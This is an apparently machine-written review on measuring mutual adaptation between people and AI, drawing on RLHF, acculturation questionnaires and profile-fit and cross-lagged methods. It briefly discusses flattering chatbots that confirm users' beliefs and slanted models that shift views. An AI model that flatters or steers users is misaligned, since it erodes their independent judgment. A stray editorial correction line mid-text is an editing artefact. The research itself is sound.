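# Measuring whether people drift toward AI norms while AI is tuned to people

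## What it means for people and AI to adapt to each other

Developers adjust AI systems to people by training chat assistants on human ratings, giving them a memory of earlier conversations, and building feeds that rank videos or products by each visitor's past clicks. People who use these systems for months may also change how they write, what they check, what they think about a question, and perhaps what they value. Researchers study how AI adjusts to people as part of *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. They have measured changes in people much less. Since the 1930s, social scientists have studied a comparable problem called *acculturation*, the change that human groups undergo in lasting contact with each other. Their concepts and tools offer a way to ask whether an AI has moved toward its users, the users toward the AI, or both.

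### How developers tune AI to people

The usual method for chat assistants is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a language model that already writes fluently. Human raters look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. From many such comparisons the developers train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a score for how good raters would find it. In a common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

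P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a chance of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. The developers then adjust the language model until its answers score highly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes the aim as making the gap between people's true preferences and the learned model of those preferences as small as possible.

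A person's rating of a single answer doesn't measure how a year of such answers would affect that person. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, object that tuning AI to such ratings treats what users prefer in the moment as a reliable guide to what will benefit them over time.

Tuning continues after training. An assistant with memory keeps notes on its user and adapts to them, and Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, point out that such systems also infer preferences that the user never stated. Tomašev and his co-authors, who work at Google DeepMind, reduce this to one line of algebra. Let V stand for the user's current values and M for the assistant's model of them. At each step,

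new M = (1 − λ) × M + λ × V

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the assistant follows. With a high λ it keeps up with the user. With a low λ it goes on serving a person who has since changed.

Recommender systems rely mostly on behaviour. *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues) describes the two standard techniques. Content filtering matches a customer's history with the attributes of products, so a buyer of running shoes sees more running gear. Collaborative filtering compares customers. If two people have liked the same films and music, the system may offer one of them a book that the other enjoyed. Both techniques treat past choices as evidence of taste, although the system influenced many of those choices. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) observes that if a model predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently,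 the visitor is more likely to watch it, which helps make the prediction true.

### Acculturation

In 1935 the Social Science Research Council in the United States appointed three anthropologists to organize the scattered research on cultural contact. In *Memorandum for the Study of Acculturation*, Redfield, Linton and Herskovits (1936) defined acculturation as "continuous first-hand contact" between groups with different cultures, followed by changes in the original cultural patterns of "either or both groups". They distinguished it from culture change in general, which is broader because cultures also change without contact, and from diffusion, the spread of a trait from one people to another, which can happen without contact of this kind. They also distinguished it from assimilation, which is at times a phase of acculturation.

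The words "either or both groups" suggest the comparison with AI. They leave the direction of change to be found by observation. Much alignment research instead assumes from the start that the AI should change to fit human values, which stay fixed. Even work that calls for a two-way view can keep this assumption. *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* (Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez, 2025) criticises developers who embed values from standard surveys into a model, and calls for a "bidirectional" process instead. Developers would ask which human values matter for a particular system and let users shape how it applies them, but they would still be adjusting the AI.

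Other entries in the 1936 outline carry over as well. The anthropologists asked whether the groups differed greatly in size, whether one dominated the other, and whether a people took up new elements voluntarily or under force. They listed three outcomes. In *acceptance*, a group takes over most of the other culture, including its inner values. In *adaptation*, it combines old and foreign traits into a working whole. In *reaction*, it turns against the foreign traits and back toward its own past. A study of AI users has to leave room for reaction too, since some people may change their writing precisely so that it does not sound like a chatbot's. (The psychologist John Berry later sorted people's responses into four strategies, by whether they keep their own culture and whether they engage with the other.)

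The analogy is limited because a language model is not a people with a shared way of life. A company can change it overnight with an update, and its text derives from human writing. In place of a culture, it has the *AI norm*, the set of default answers, styles and judgments that a given model produces when nobody has told it to take a side. The analogy is most useful as a plan for observing two parties in contact and measuring both over time.

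### What can change, and how fast

A person's values, attitudes, judgments, habits and style are different things to measure. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's definition of a value as a belief about desirable ends or conduct that holds across situations and guides how people choose and evaluate. An attitude concerns one object, such as a tax or a politician. A judgment is an answer to a particular question on a particular occasion. Habits are repeated actions, such as checking a source or asking a chatbot first. Style is wording and tone.

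People may adapt to AI faster in some ways than in others. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) arranges preferences in four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity, and abstract values. Hunger or the nearness of a reward can change a want within an hour, while values persist for long periods across whole societies. If this holds for AI use, a user's wording could shift within one conversation while their values took years to change, or never changed.

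*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a small experiment, shows that such measures can give different results. In it, 200 US adults reasoned about a decision, some with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and others with a non-interactive AI control. The chatbots' instructions did not mention values. Participants in all three chatbot groups gave more weight to personal concerns than the control group did, but this shift had receded by the next task. They also carried words and meaning from their conversations into advice they wrote afterwards, though the study detected no convergence in the advice itself or in the direction of their values. A vocabulary count alone would have detected an influence that a values test one task later would have missed.

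Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people partly construct their preferences when asked for them, so choosing, rating and pricing the same options can produce different answers. If two surveys word a question differently, their results may therefore differ even if the people surveyed have not changed.

### Why rising agreement does not show who moved

Suppose a user and an assistant both rate, from 0 to 10, how much kindness should outweigh bluntness in criticism. The user answers 3 and the assistant answers 7. A month later, the gap between their ratings has shrunk from 4 to 2.8, which could have happened in at least three ways.

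| What happened | User after a month | Assistant after a month | Distance | Where they would finally meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the assistant adapted | 3.0 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Only the user adapted | 4.2 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 7 |
| Both adapted equally | 3.6 | 6.4 | 2.8 | 5 |

A longer record of agreement would not show how much each side moved toward the other. Tomašev and colleagues combine their updating rule for the assistant, which has rate λ, with a rule that moves the user toward the assistant, new V = V + α × (M − V), where α is the strength of the AI's influence. If nothing else acts on the user, the two rules together multiply the distance between user and assistant by (1 − α − λ) at every step. A researcher can therefore estimate the sum of α and λ from a record of agreement, but not each value separately. That sum is 0.3 in every row of the table, even though the histories end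 in very different places. To separate the two values, a researcher has to compare each side with a fixed earlier snapshot of the other.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner found the same ambiguity in the theory of prediction. A platform that deploys a new model can reduce its errors by *learning*, which fits the model to people as they currently are, or by *steering*, which moves people to where they are easier to predict. Its total error after deployment is the error it would have made on the old population plus the increase or decrease caused by the change in the population. Good predictions after deployment therefore don't prove that the platform understood anybody. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes an extreme case where predictions exactly match the outcomes they bring about and pass strict statistical tests of validity, but explain none of the variation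 in those outcomes.

### Drift, persuasion and learning

*Drift toward AI norms* is a lasting shift in a person's values, habits or judgments toward the AI norm, caused by using the AI. The shift in the 200-person experiment does not count as drift, because it had receded by the next task.

Directed persuasion is influence by a system that someone has instructed to push a chosen view. Much of the best-known evidence on AI influence comes from studies of directed persuasion. Tomašev and his co-authors cite an experiment in which writing with a slanted language model shifted people's views on policy, and another in which short AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, for at least two months. These results show that conversation with an AI can change minds, but they don't show whether ordinary use does so when no one has told the system to push a view.

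Movement can also lead away from the model's default. Lopez-Lopez and her... 

[Correction: the paragraph above breaks off mid-sentence. Delete it and use the following one.]

People can also move away from the model's default. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues define drift more broadly, as a gradual and often unnoticed shift from a baseline toward a state that would not typically arise without the AI. A chatbot that flatters its user can cause such a shift by confirming what the user already believes, which may leave the user further from the AI norm than before. A personalised assistant can also keep people from changing. In the equations above, the pull is toward the assistant's record of the user's own past, and Tomašev and colleagues call the resulting danger *value lock-in*.

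Learning something true from an AI is harder to separate from drift, because the learner also comes to resemble the AI. According to Brinkmann and colleagues, for example, the quality of professional Go players' decisions barely improved from 1950 to 2016, then rose suddenly after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. The players also developed moves unlike both AlphaGo's and those of earlier humans, so they were not simply copying the machine. Another Go program graded their decisions, but winning and losing provide a standard outside both human and machine opinion. Questions of value have no such standard, so a study of values can more easily report that people moved toward the AI than that they were wrong to.

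People's priorities shift as they age, and generations differ, so researchers need to compare AI users with non-users to separate these changes from the effects of AI. But AI may also affect non-users indirectly. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues describe how one family member who becomes certain about politics through using AI could lower the standard of proof for a whole household. If that happens, comparing the two groups understates the effect. Researchers also can't safely rely on asking users whether they have changed. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites experiments by Glickman and Sharot in which small errors of judgment grew over repeated interaction with AI without participants realizing that AI had contributed.

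### Research on adaptation in both directions

Shen and colleagues made the broadest attempt to bring the two directions together. They searched 34,213 publications from January 2019 to January 2024 and selected 411 for review. Their framework, *bidirectional human-AI alignment*, has two halves. "Aligning AI to humans" covers how people specify values and how developers build them into systems. "Aligning humans to AI" covers how people learn to understand and criticise AI, and how individuals and societies change their behaviour in response to it. Most of the work on specifying values used explicit feedback such as ratings, and how AI affects behaviour and social relationships remained largely unexplored. In *Position* (2025), a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, the team again called for research on long-term interaction.

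The second half of the framework, human adaptation, includes both courses that teach people to spot a chatbot's mistakes and unnoticed changes in social norms. A measurement must separate the two because only the changes in norms could be drift.

In a smaller review, *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) examined 50 works on people and AI sharing a task and counted how many observed adaptation. Twenty-three used a single-shot design with no adaptation by either side, eight had the AI adapting to the human, 12 documented humans adapting to the AI, and seven showed mutual adaptation. Only 11 of the 50 followed the interaction beyond a single episode. Moghaddam and Alipour conclude that a single-shot design cannot measure mutual change, loss of skill or growing sameness, because these develop over time. They chose the works to cover the range of mechanisms, so the counts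 don't show how common each kind of study is in the field, and the subject was teamwork more than values. Even so, seven works showing mutual adaptation is a low number for a collection of 50 assembled around adaptation.

Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) argue in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that studies may need to record human behaviour, machine behaviour and the changes in their interaction over many rounds. In a better-designed experiment they cite, pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles, with or without automatic braking and steering. The experimenters tracked who gave way in each round and continued after they switched the assistance off. This revealed effects on reciprocity that measuring only immediate performance would have missed.

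### Human adaptation as skill and as risk

Shen and colleagues treat much human adaptation as desirable. They want people to become more literate in AI, to correct their ideas about what a system can do, and to trust it as much as its record warrants. Brinkmann and colleagues likewise expect skill in working with language models to become more valuable.

Other researchers stress the danger. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues regard unnoticed drift as a substantial loss of agency, and Denton and colleagues list unconscious alignment with an AI's traits or beliefs as a long-term risk. According to Computer Weekly, the International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and memory and encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Moghaddam and Alipour see both the benefit and the danger. They want designers to make human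 learning a goal and to monitor for the loss of the distinct knowledge that made the human partner useful.

Part of this disagreement is about different kinds of change. A person can pick up the habit of writing better prompts without any change in values. The harder dispute is over changes in what people want. Kanwal and Tran consider AI influence on preferences unavoidable and note that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose. They would judge the influence by whether people endorse the change on reflection, whether it rests on sound information and whether it is free of manipulation. On that view, a large change can be acceptable and a small one objectionable, so measuring how far people have moved is not enough to judge whether the change is acceptable.

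## Acculturation questionnaires and how well they predict change

Psychologists usually measure how far an immigrant has moved toward a new culture by having the immigrant fill out a questionnaire. They have argued for decades about what to ask and how to score the answers, and anyone who writes a questionnaire for AI users will face the same problems.

### From one scale to two

Early models placed the old culture and the new one at opposite ends of a single scale, so moving toward one meant moving away from the other. In the sociologist Milton Gordon's 1964 version, migrants gradually replace the values, behaviour and identity of their heritage culture with those of the new society. A middle score on such a scale could describe someone who is comfortable in both cultures or in neither.

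From the 1970s, John Berry treated people's relationships to their old culture and to the new one as two separate questions, rather than as opposite ends of a single scale. His four acculturation strategies come from combining the answers.

| | Takes up the mainstream culture | Does not take it up |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the heritage culture** | Integration | Separation |
| **Gives up the heritage culture** | Assimilation | Marginalization |

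*Is Acculturation Unidimensional or Bidimensional?* (Ryder, Alden and Paulhus, 2000) compared the two models in 728 people, most of them ethnic Chinese. How strongly people identified with one culture varied more or less independently of how strongly they identified with the other, and each identification had its own pattern of correlations with personality and adjustment. This favors the bidimensional model, since the unidimensional model predicts that people who identify strongly with one culture will identify weakly with the other.

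A single scale running from "I rely on my own judgment" to "I rely on AI" can only record more reliance on AI as less reliance on one's own judgment. A lawyer who lets a chatbot set the tone of her work emails but writes to her friends exactly as before would score near the middle, as if she had partly switched to AI in both settings.

Floyd Rudmin criticized Berry's four boxes in 2003 on conceptual and statistical grounds, and Bierwiaczonek and Kunst (2021), in *Revisiting the Integration Hypothesis*, note that several researchers would rather keep the two scores separate than sort people into types. A common way to sort people is to cut each scale at its midpoint. On a scale from 1 to 9, a person whose mainstream score rises from 5.1 to 8.9 then stays in the same box, while a person whose score rises from 4.9 to 5.1 moves to another. People are also spread unevenly across the boxes. In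 the longitudinal samples for which Bierwiaczonek and Kunst could work out strategies, 69 percent of people counted as integrated and under 4 percent as marginalized. A study of change should keep the two continuous scores, because sorting people into boxes loses a lot of information.

### The Vancouver Index of Acculturation

Ryder and his co-authors built the Vancouver Index, a questionnaire based on the two-dimensional model. Researchers still use it, and it appears in the 2026 documentation of the HBCD Study, an American study of early child development. Its 20 statements cover ten domains, with one statement about the heritage culture and one about the mainstream culture in each. *Cervical Cancer Screening and Chinese Women* (Chang, Woo and colleagues, 2013) lists the domains as cultural traditions, marriage partner, social activities, comfort in professional relationships, entertainment,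 behaviour, the upkeep of cultural practices, values, humour and social relationships.

*Vancouver Index of Acculturation (VIA)* (Paulhus, 2013) includes the statement "I enjoy the jokes and humor of my heritage culture" and a paired statement about "white American jokes and humor". Respondents rate each statement from 1 (disagree) to 9 (agree). The heritage score is the average of the ten odd-numbered items, and the mainstream score is the average of the ten even-numbered items. Scores of 8 and 6 indicate a fairly strong attachment to both cultures.

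*The Vancouver Index of Acculturation (VIA)* (Testa, Doucerain and colleagues, 2019) explains why the items ask how much people agree with statements rather than how often they do things. Time spent watching American films can't be spent watching Korean ones, so questions about time would push the scores for the two cultures in opposite directions even for someone who loves both. Usage logs have the same problem as a measure of AI influence, because an hour with a chatbot takes time from some other activity whether or not it changes the user.

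Testa and colleagues also examined which items 224 immigrants to Canada and 266 to Italy found easy to endorse. Items about social contact were the easiest on average, and items about traditions and values were harder. On the Canadian mainstream scale, four items about social activities, work, entertainment and friends averaged 7.58 out of 9, against 6.13 for four about traditions, typical behaviour, cultural practices and values. The team concluded that all the items still belong to one dimension, with values further along it. That is reasonable for comparing immigrants, but when the scale is used to track change, a rising total doesn't show which items rose. If the four items about traditions and values stayed the same and the other six each rose by two points, the mainstream score would still rise by 1.2 points.

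A second result is more troubling for repeated use of the scale. Three items worked differently for recent and long-settled immigrants in Italy, though the differences were negligible in Canada. At the same overall level of acculturation, newer arrivals in Italy were less likely to endorse the items about making Italian friends, making friends from their own culture, and believing in heritage values. So an immigrant's answer to a friendship item might go up over the years partly because the item has come to mean something else to them. "Typical of AI" could easily mean something different to a person after two years and several model updates than it did in their first week with a chatbot.

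The scale also does not always work well across countries. *Preliminary Psychometric Evaluation of the Vancouver Index of Acculturation (VIA)* (2026) tested it on 236 East Asian adults in Britain. The two-factor structure fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.84 (researchers usually want at least 0.90). The heritage items were consistent with one another, but the mainstream items were weaker, and respondents found several items culturally ambiguous. Respondents are unlikely to find "AI" clearer than "mainstream British", which may be too vague for some.

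### Two item pairs rewritten for AI

According to the scoring notes in UBC Department of Psychology's *The Vancouver Index of Acculturation (VIA)*, researchers can replace the name of the mainstream culture with another, such as "British". Replacing it with "AI" is a bigger step. The examples below make this change to an easy pair of items and a hard pair.

| Domain | Original pair | Version for AI users |
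|---|---|---|
| Comfort | "I am comfortable interacting with" people of my heritage culture / typical American people | I am comfortable working through a problem with other people / with an AI assistant |
| Values | "I believe in" the values of my heritage culture / mainstream American values | I believe in the values I held before I used AI / the values that AI assistants express |

The comfort pair still makes sense when applied to AI. People can answer both halves, and could score high on both, one or neither. But the AI half now measures ease with a tool. A programmer might circle 9 in the first week and for the next five years, whether her opinions moved toward the model's, away from them, or not at all. The item would measure how well she had taken to the technology, but not how it had changed her.

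The values pair is closer to the question, but it doesn't work. Its first half relies on people's memory of what they used to believe, which they report poorly. In experiments, many people fail to notice when someone swaps a choice they have just made for a different one. The second half assumes that users know what values an assistant expresses, but they see only its answers, which differ between models and which a personalised assistant may have adjusted toward their own views. The two halves also overlap heavily, because language models learned from human writing. A person who has valued honesty since childhood could circle 9 for both without AI having influenced them.

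The problem is worse with a user who has drifted without noticing. She would think of the new values as her own, so she would circle 9 for her old values and perhaps 3 for the AI's, and her score would look like that of someone who had resisted. The measure therefore fails in the cases where drift is hardest to detect by other means.

Researchers could instead remove the labels and ask for a concrete judgment, such as how far kindness should outweigh bluntness in criticism. They would put the same question to the model, then repeat both measurements some months later. Respondents would not have to judge what AI values or what they themselves were like in the past. This would not be an acculturation scale in the usual sense, because it measures the distance between a person's answers and the model's rather than identification, which the Vancouver Index measures.

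Identification is still worth measuring alongside distance, because distance alone would not explain why a user had moved. A user in *reaction*, who roughens his style on purpose, would score higher over time on identification with human ways and lower on identification with AI ways.

### When the majority changes

Despite the two-sided definition of 1936, most acculturation research followed immigrants and minorities. *The Missing Side of Acculturation* (Kunst, Lefringhausen and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the much smaller literature on majority members who change through contact with them. Its standard for acculturation is fairly demanding. People have to build parts of the other culture into what they do by default, as when non-Muslims fast with friends during Ramadan or young people pick up pronunciations that eventually become a dialect. Knowing about another group's customs is not enough.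 The same distinction is useful for AI, where it may be drift if people use phrases a chatbot often uses in a letter they write without one, but not if they only recognise those phrases.

Researchers have mostly borrowed their tools from research on minorities. In *Locals' Bidimensional Acculturation Model*, Lefringhausen and Marshall (2016) rewrote the Vancouver Index for locals. Half of their version is about keeping the national culture, and the other half is about adapting to cultural diversity at home. They found the expected two dimensions in 218 Americans. Haugen and Kunst (2017) found that majority members in Norway who saw immigrants as a threat adopted less from other cultures and kept more of their own.

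Across the samples in the review, sizeable shares of majority members followed integration or separation, and very few assimilated or became marginalized. One of the most common patterns, which Kunst and colleagues call "diffuse", was to have no clear preference for any of the four strategies. Berry's scheme was designed for people who have to take some position on a new culture because they live in it, and many majority members evidently don't have to take one.

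The review also reports more adoption among people who are more open, less conscientious and less nationalistic, and who have more contact with other groups. These associations don't show that contact causes adoption, because open people may both seek out contact and take up new customs easily. Early and heavy users of AI probably differ from other people in similar ways. Measuring the same people repeatedly helps, because it can at least show which change came first. Lefringhausen and colleagues have done this with members of the English majority over three survey waves.

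Sidler and colleagues cover both groups at once with a four-dimensional measure of attitudes to mutual acculturation. An AI version about how far users should adjust to assistants, and assistants to users, would be easy to write, but it would measure opinions about who should change and couldn't show whether either had.

AI users resemble newcomers in that they enter a system other people built, learn its conventions because doing so is useful, and have no say over its defaults. In most other respects they resemble the majority. They stay in their own society and language, can usually stop using the assistant, and may adopt elements from several assistants at once, much as Kunst and colleagues describe majority members taking elements from several minorities. Many AI users may well turn out to be diffuse.

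Neither comparison holds when it comes to power. In the research on majorities, the group asked to change has more social, political and economic power, and it resists partly because its status is threatened. AI users have no such position toward the companies that run their assistants. Social acceptance is also a large part of what immigrants gain or lose, but there is no community of AIs that could welcome or reject a user who adopted its ways. Researchers can therefore keep the two separate dimensions and the diffuse category, but shouldn't carry over predictions about who will adapt and why.

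### What the scales have predicted

For decades, researchers used these scales mainly to test the claim that immigrants do best if they keep their own culture and also take up the new one. Bierwiaczonek and Kunst tested this claim twice. Their outcome was *adaptation*, meaning how well a person is doing (the 1936 memorandum used the same word for the blending of cultures). It includes psychological adaptation, such as depression, self-esteem and life satisfaction, and sociocultural adaptation, such as school grades and social competence.

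They first reanalysed a 2013 meta-analysis by Nguyen and Benet-Martínez of 83 mostly correlational studies with 23,197 participants. That work had reported a correlation of 0.50 between integration and adaptation, which would be strong. The figure came from an unusual statistic, the counternull, which is the effect size that the data support exactly as well as they support zero. It is generally much larger than the average effect. With an ordinary weighted average, Bierwiaczonek and Kunst got these correlations:

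| Predictor | Correlation with adaptation | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | 0.09 | 0.8% |
| Mainstream orientation | 0.12 | 1.4% |
| Heritage orientation | 0.11 | 1.2% |

Even these small figures may not reflect any influence of acculturation. People high in neuroticism, for instance, tend to engage less with both cultures and to feel worse.

The second analysis pooled 19 longitudinal studies with 6,791 participants, most of them samples of international students or of migrant children and adolescents. It used a cross-lagged model, which in its simplest form is

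later adaptation = a × earlier adaptation + b × earlier acculturation + error

The term with *a* accounts for the tendency of people who are doing well now to be doing well later. The term with *b* measures what earlier acculturation adds to the forecast, which was very little. The largest effect was for separation, which at the first wave predicted slightly worse sociocultural adaptation at the second (b = −0.13, less than 1.7 percent of the variance). The effects of integration were close to zero and changed sign between waves. Even these estimates may overstate the effects, because the model mixes lasting differences between people with changes within a person. Bierwiaczonek and Kunst tried a version that separates the two, but it did not run properly on their data.

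These weak results count against the theory that acculturation style determines how well people do, but not against the questionnaires as detectors of change, because the meta-analyses did not test whether scores change when a person's culture changes. A questionnaire might accurately track an immigrant's changing attachment to a culture even if that attachment has little to do with later depression or grades.

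The pooled studies don't show that acculturation questionnaires detect change. To show that, researchers would have to compare changes in scores with an independent record, such as observed behaviour or the person's actual judgments at two dates. There is some reason to doubt that the two would match, because De Leersnyder, Mesquita and Kim found that immigrants' attitudes toward the two cultures did not predict how closely their emotions fitted the majority's pattern. The pooled studies also used a mixture of measures, including social contact and group identity, so their results can't be used to judge the Vancouver Index separately.

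For AI, the main lesson of the meta-analyses is that evidence from a survey that some users identify strongly with AI ways of working does not show whether they are better or worse off. To find that out, researchers have to measure well-being and competence directly, and over time.

### A three-wave study of "AI acculturation"

Researchers at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany have applied the term "acculturation" directly to AI. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence and Culture*, Hümmer, Shyiramunda and Cummings-Koether (2025) describe a survey of academics and business people that uses the same questionnaire in three waves between January and July 2025. They write of tracing "AI acculturation" from initial resistance through exploratory adoption to cultural embedding. As described, the design is promising because it includes a section on cultural orientations and the planned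 analysis would follow individuals from wave to wave.

The 2025 article is about methods, however, and the results are in other papers. Its discussion refers to "empirical findings", but the article states that the work "does not employ empirical data" and that its example datasets are synthetic.

*Cultural Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Cummings-Koether, Durner and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 21 people in the first wave. Its measures include a standard values questionnaire, Hofstede's Values Survey Module, but it gives no value scores. It reports how often people used AI, how much they trusted it, and what they thought about culture and AI. Seventeen of the 21 agreed that culture influences how people use AI, but this is an opinion about culture. Showing a change in anyone's values would require value scores from at least two waves.

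*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) covers all three waves, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Between the first and last waves, daily AI use rose from 52 to 96 percent. The share of people who tackled hard problems by thinking first, then searching the internet, then asking ChatGPT rose from 14 to 39 percent, or from three people to nine. These habits are the study's best evidence of change. The paper leaves the influence on culture to a separate article.

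The question closest to a moral judgment was whether using AI for an academic thesis is cheating. Two thirds said yes in the first wave (14 of 21), 39 percent in the second (14 of 36) and 70 percent in the third (16 of 23). Hümmer and colleagues read this as a period of uncertainty followed by a return to stricter standards. But people joined and left between waves, and the share of students rose from 43 to 61 percent between the first and the second. The whole swing could be a *composition effect*, a change in the average that comes from different people answering. The planned tests on individuals might have settled this, but the 2026 paper reports only percentages and averages for each wave. The study also had no comparison group of people who did not use AI.

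Average ratings of data safety, one of the trust measures, fell from 5.9 to 4.9 on an eight-point scale. The 2026 paper describes 8 as the safe end and presents the fall as growing caution. The first-wave paper reports the same 5.9 but describes 8 as the unsafe end, which would mean participants became less worried. The direction of the change is unknown until someone checks the original questionnaire.

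The study measured adoption, trust, working habits and a few opinions about proper use, in a small group whose membership changed. The researchers did not publish a measure of values at two points in time. They also did not report asking ChatGPT the same questions, so even if every participant had stayed for all three waves, the results could not show whether their views on cheating had moved toward or away from the AI norm.

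## Comparing answer profiles to see which side moved

People who have changed without noticing can't report the change on a questionnaire. Psychologists who study immigrants avoid this problem by asking them only about their own experience, then calculating how closely their answers resemble the majority's. Researchers could compare a person's answers with a language model's in the same way, and if they collected answers from both at two dates, they could also work out which side moved.

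### Emotional fit

De Leersnyder, Mesquita and Kim developed the method in *Where do my emotions belong?* (2011) to find out whether immigrants' emotions come to resemble those of the people around them. Participants recalled a recent event of a given kind, such as an occasion at home when they felt good about themselves. They then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they had felt each of 20 emotions, including pride, shame and irritation. The researchers averaged the majority group's ratings for the same kind of event and correlated each immigrant's ratings with those averages. This correlation is the person's *profile fit* with the majority.

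If h stands for one person's ratings, m for the majority's averages, and a bar for the mean over all the emotions, then

r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²]

The value runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the emotions a person felt most strongly are also the ones the majority felt most strongly. Participants didn't need to know the majority's pattern or have an opinion about it. When scoring majority members, De Leersnyder and colleagues left each person's own ratings out of the average, because including them would have inflated the fit.

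### Exposure predicted fit better than attitudes did

The team first compared 47 Korean immigrants and their descendants in Southern California with 44 European Americans. The European Americans' average fit with their own group's pattern was 0.64, so even ordinary members of a culture differ somewhat from its average. Average fit with that same pattern was 0.50 for the Korean immigrants and 0.70 for Korean Americans born in the United States, who did not differ reliably from the European Americans. In Belgium, average fit with the Belgian pattern was 0.61 for 83 Belgians, 0.57 for 85 Turkish Belgians born there, and 0.53 for 59 who had immigrated.

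Within the immigrant groups, fit rose with exposure. Among immigrants of the same age, each extra year in the country was associated with a fit 0.011 higher in the United States and 0.013 higher in Belgium. (These figures use Fisher's transformation, which stretches high correlations to make them easier to compare, so 0.50 becomes 0.55.) Koreans who had more contact with European Americans also had a better fit. Among the Turkish Belgians, contact was weakly linked to fit, and only in unpleasant situations.

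The team measured acculturation attitudes with items from the Vancouver Index. Wanting to adopt the majority's values and customs did not predict fit in either country. Koreans who were keener on social contact with Americans fit better, but the same attitude did not predict fit among the Turkish Belgians. The abstract's broader statement that acculturation attitudes did not predict fit therefore needs qualifying.

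The samples were small, so the study could have missed a modest link between values and fit. Still, the result suggests that a survey of attitudes to AI can't replace a comparison of answers, because a user may have come to judge like a chatbot despite disliking chatbots, or may have changed very little despite admiring them.

The study surveyed each participant once, comparing long-settled immigrants with recent ones, and De Leersnyder and colleagues state that they cannot tell whether contact led to fit or the reverse. Participants also described different events from their own lives, so immigrants may have reported more American emotions because they were in more American situations or because they had begun to see the same situations differently. An AI study can avoid this second problem by asking the person and the model identical questions.

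The choice of reference group also affects the results. When the team replaced the Belgian community sample with 188 university students, the gap between Belgians and immigrants widened, and age at immigration no longer predicted fit. *Tuning in emotionally* (Jasini, De Leersnyder and colleagues, 2019) compared pupils of immigrant origin both with the majority culture at large and with the majority members around them. Contact with majority peers was the better predictor of fit with the people nearby. Similarly, an AI user can be compared with the model's default answers or with those of their own assistant, which may remember months of conversation. Drift toward AI norms means drift toward the default answers. A personalised assistant is a poor reference, since the user's fit with it can rise simply because the assistant has learned to agree.

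### Fit with the culture people came from

If people can keep one culture while taking up another, one fit score is not enough to measure both. In *My Emotions Belong Here and There*, De Leersnyder, Kim and Mesquita therefore compared 49 Korean Americans with 80 Koreans in Korea, and 144 Turkish Belgians with 250 Turks in Turkey. On the Fisher scale, the Koreans' average fit with the Korean pattern was 1.05, against 0.74 for the Korean Americans and 0.63 for European Americans. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically reliable, so by this measure Korean Americans were not clearly closer to the Korean pattern than people with no Korean background.

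Having Korean friends predicted the Korean Americans' fit with the Korean pattern, though only in unpleasant situations. Years spent in Korea did not predict fit. The setting may also matter. When Korean Americans described events at home, their emotions fitted the Korean pattern slightly better than the American one (0.76 against 0.66, just short of statistical significance), while at work or school there was no difference.

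A similar study of AI users would need a second reference set of human answers, ideally collected before the users started using AI. It would also need to test people both with and without the assistant. Someone who judges like the model when using it at work but like their friends at home has learned a second way of answering, which is a smaller change than losing the first.

### What a cross-lagged model can infer

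To find out whether contact or fit comes first, researchers have to follow people over time. Jasini, De Leersnyder and colleagues (2023), in *Do minorities' friendships with majority culture members and their emotional fit*, followed 3,216 minority and 2,283 majority youths. They used a cross-lagged panel model like the one that Bierwiaczonek and Kunst applied to adaptation, but with an equation for each direction:

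later fit = a × earlier fit + b × earlier friendships + error

later friendships = c × earlier friendships + d × earlier fit + error

A positive b means that, among young people who started with the same fit, those with more majority friends had a higher fit later. A positive d means that, among those who started with the same number of majority friends, those with a higher fit had more majority friends later. The results supported both directions when the researchers counted friendships from the young people's own reports, and gave partial support when they counted only pairs of classmates who had named each other as friends. De Leersnyder has also described such a two-way link over one-year intervals.

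An AI version would measure people's AI use instead of their friendships, and how closely their answers fit the model's default answers. Researchers could then test whether heavy users drift toward the model, whether people who already think like the model use it more, or both.

The standard model has a well-known flaw, however. Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed that lasting differences between people can produce cross-lagged effects that don't exist, or give real ones the wrong sign. Suppose AI use and fit are both fixed traits, with a correlation of 0.5 between them, and neither influences the other. Suppose also that 60 percent of the variation in each survey score reflects the trait and 40 percent is passing noise. Two measurements of the same trait then correlate at 0.60, and a measurement of one trait correlates with a measurement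 of the other at 0.30. The model estimates

b = (0.30 − 0.30 × 0.60) / (1 − 0.30²) ≈ 0.13

although the true effect is zero. The noise causes the error. One noisy fit score doesn't fully capture a person's lasting fit, so the AI-use score picks up some of what it misses. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* reports simulations in which, under realistic assumptions, the standard model was very likely to find effects of this false kind.

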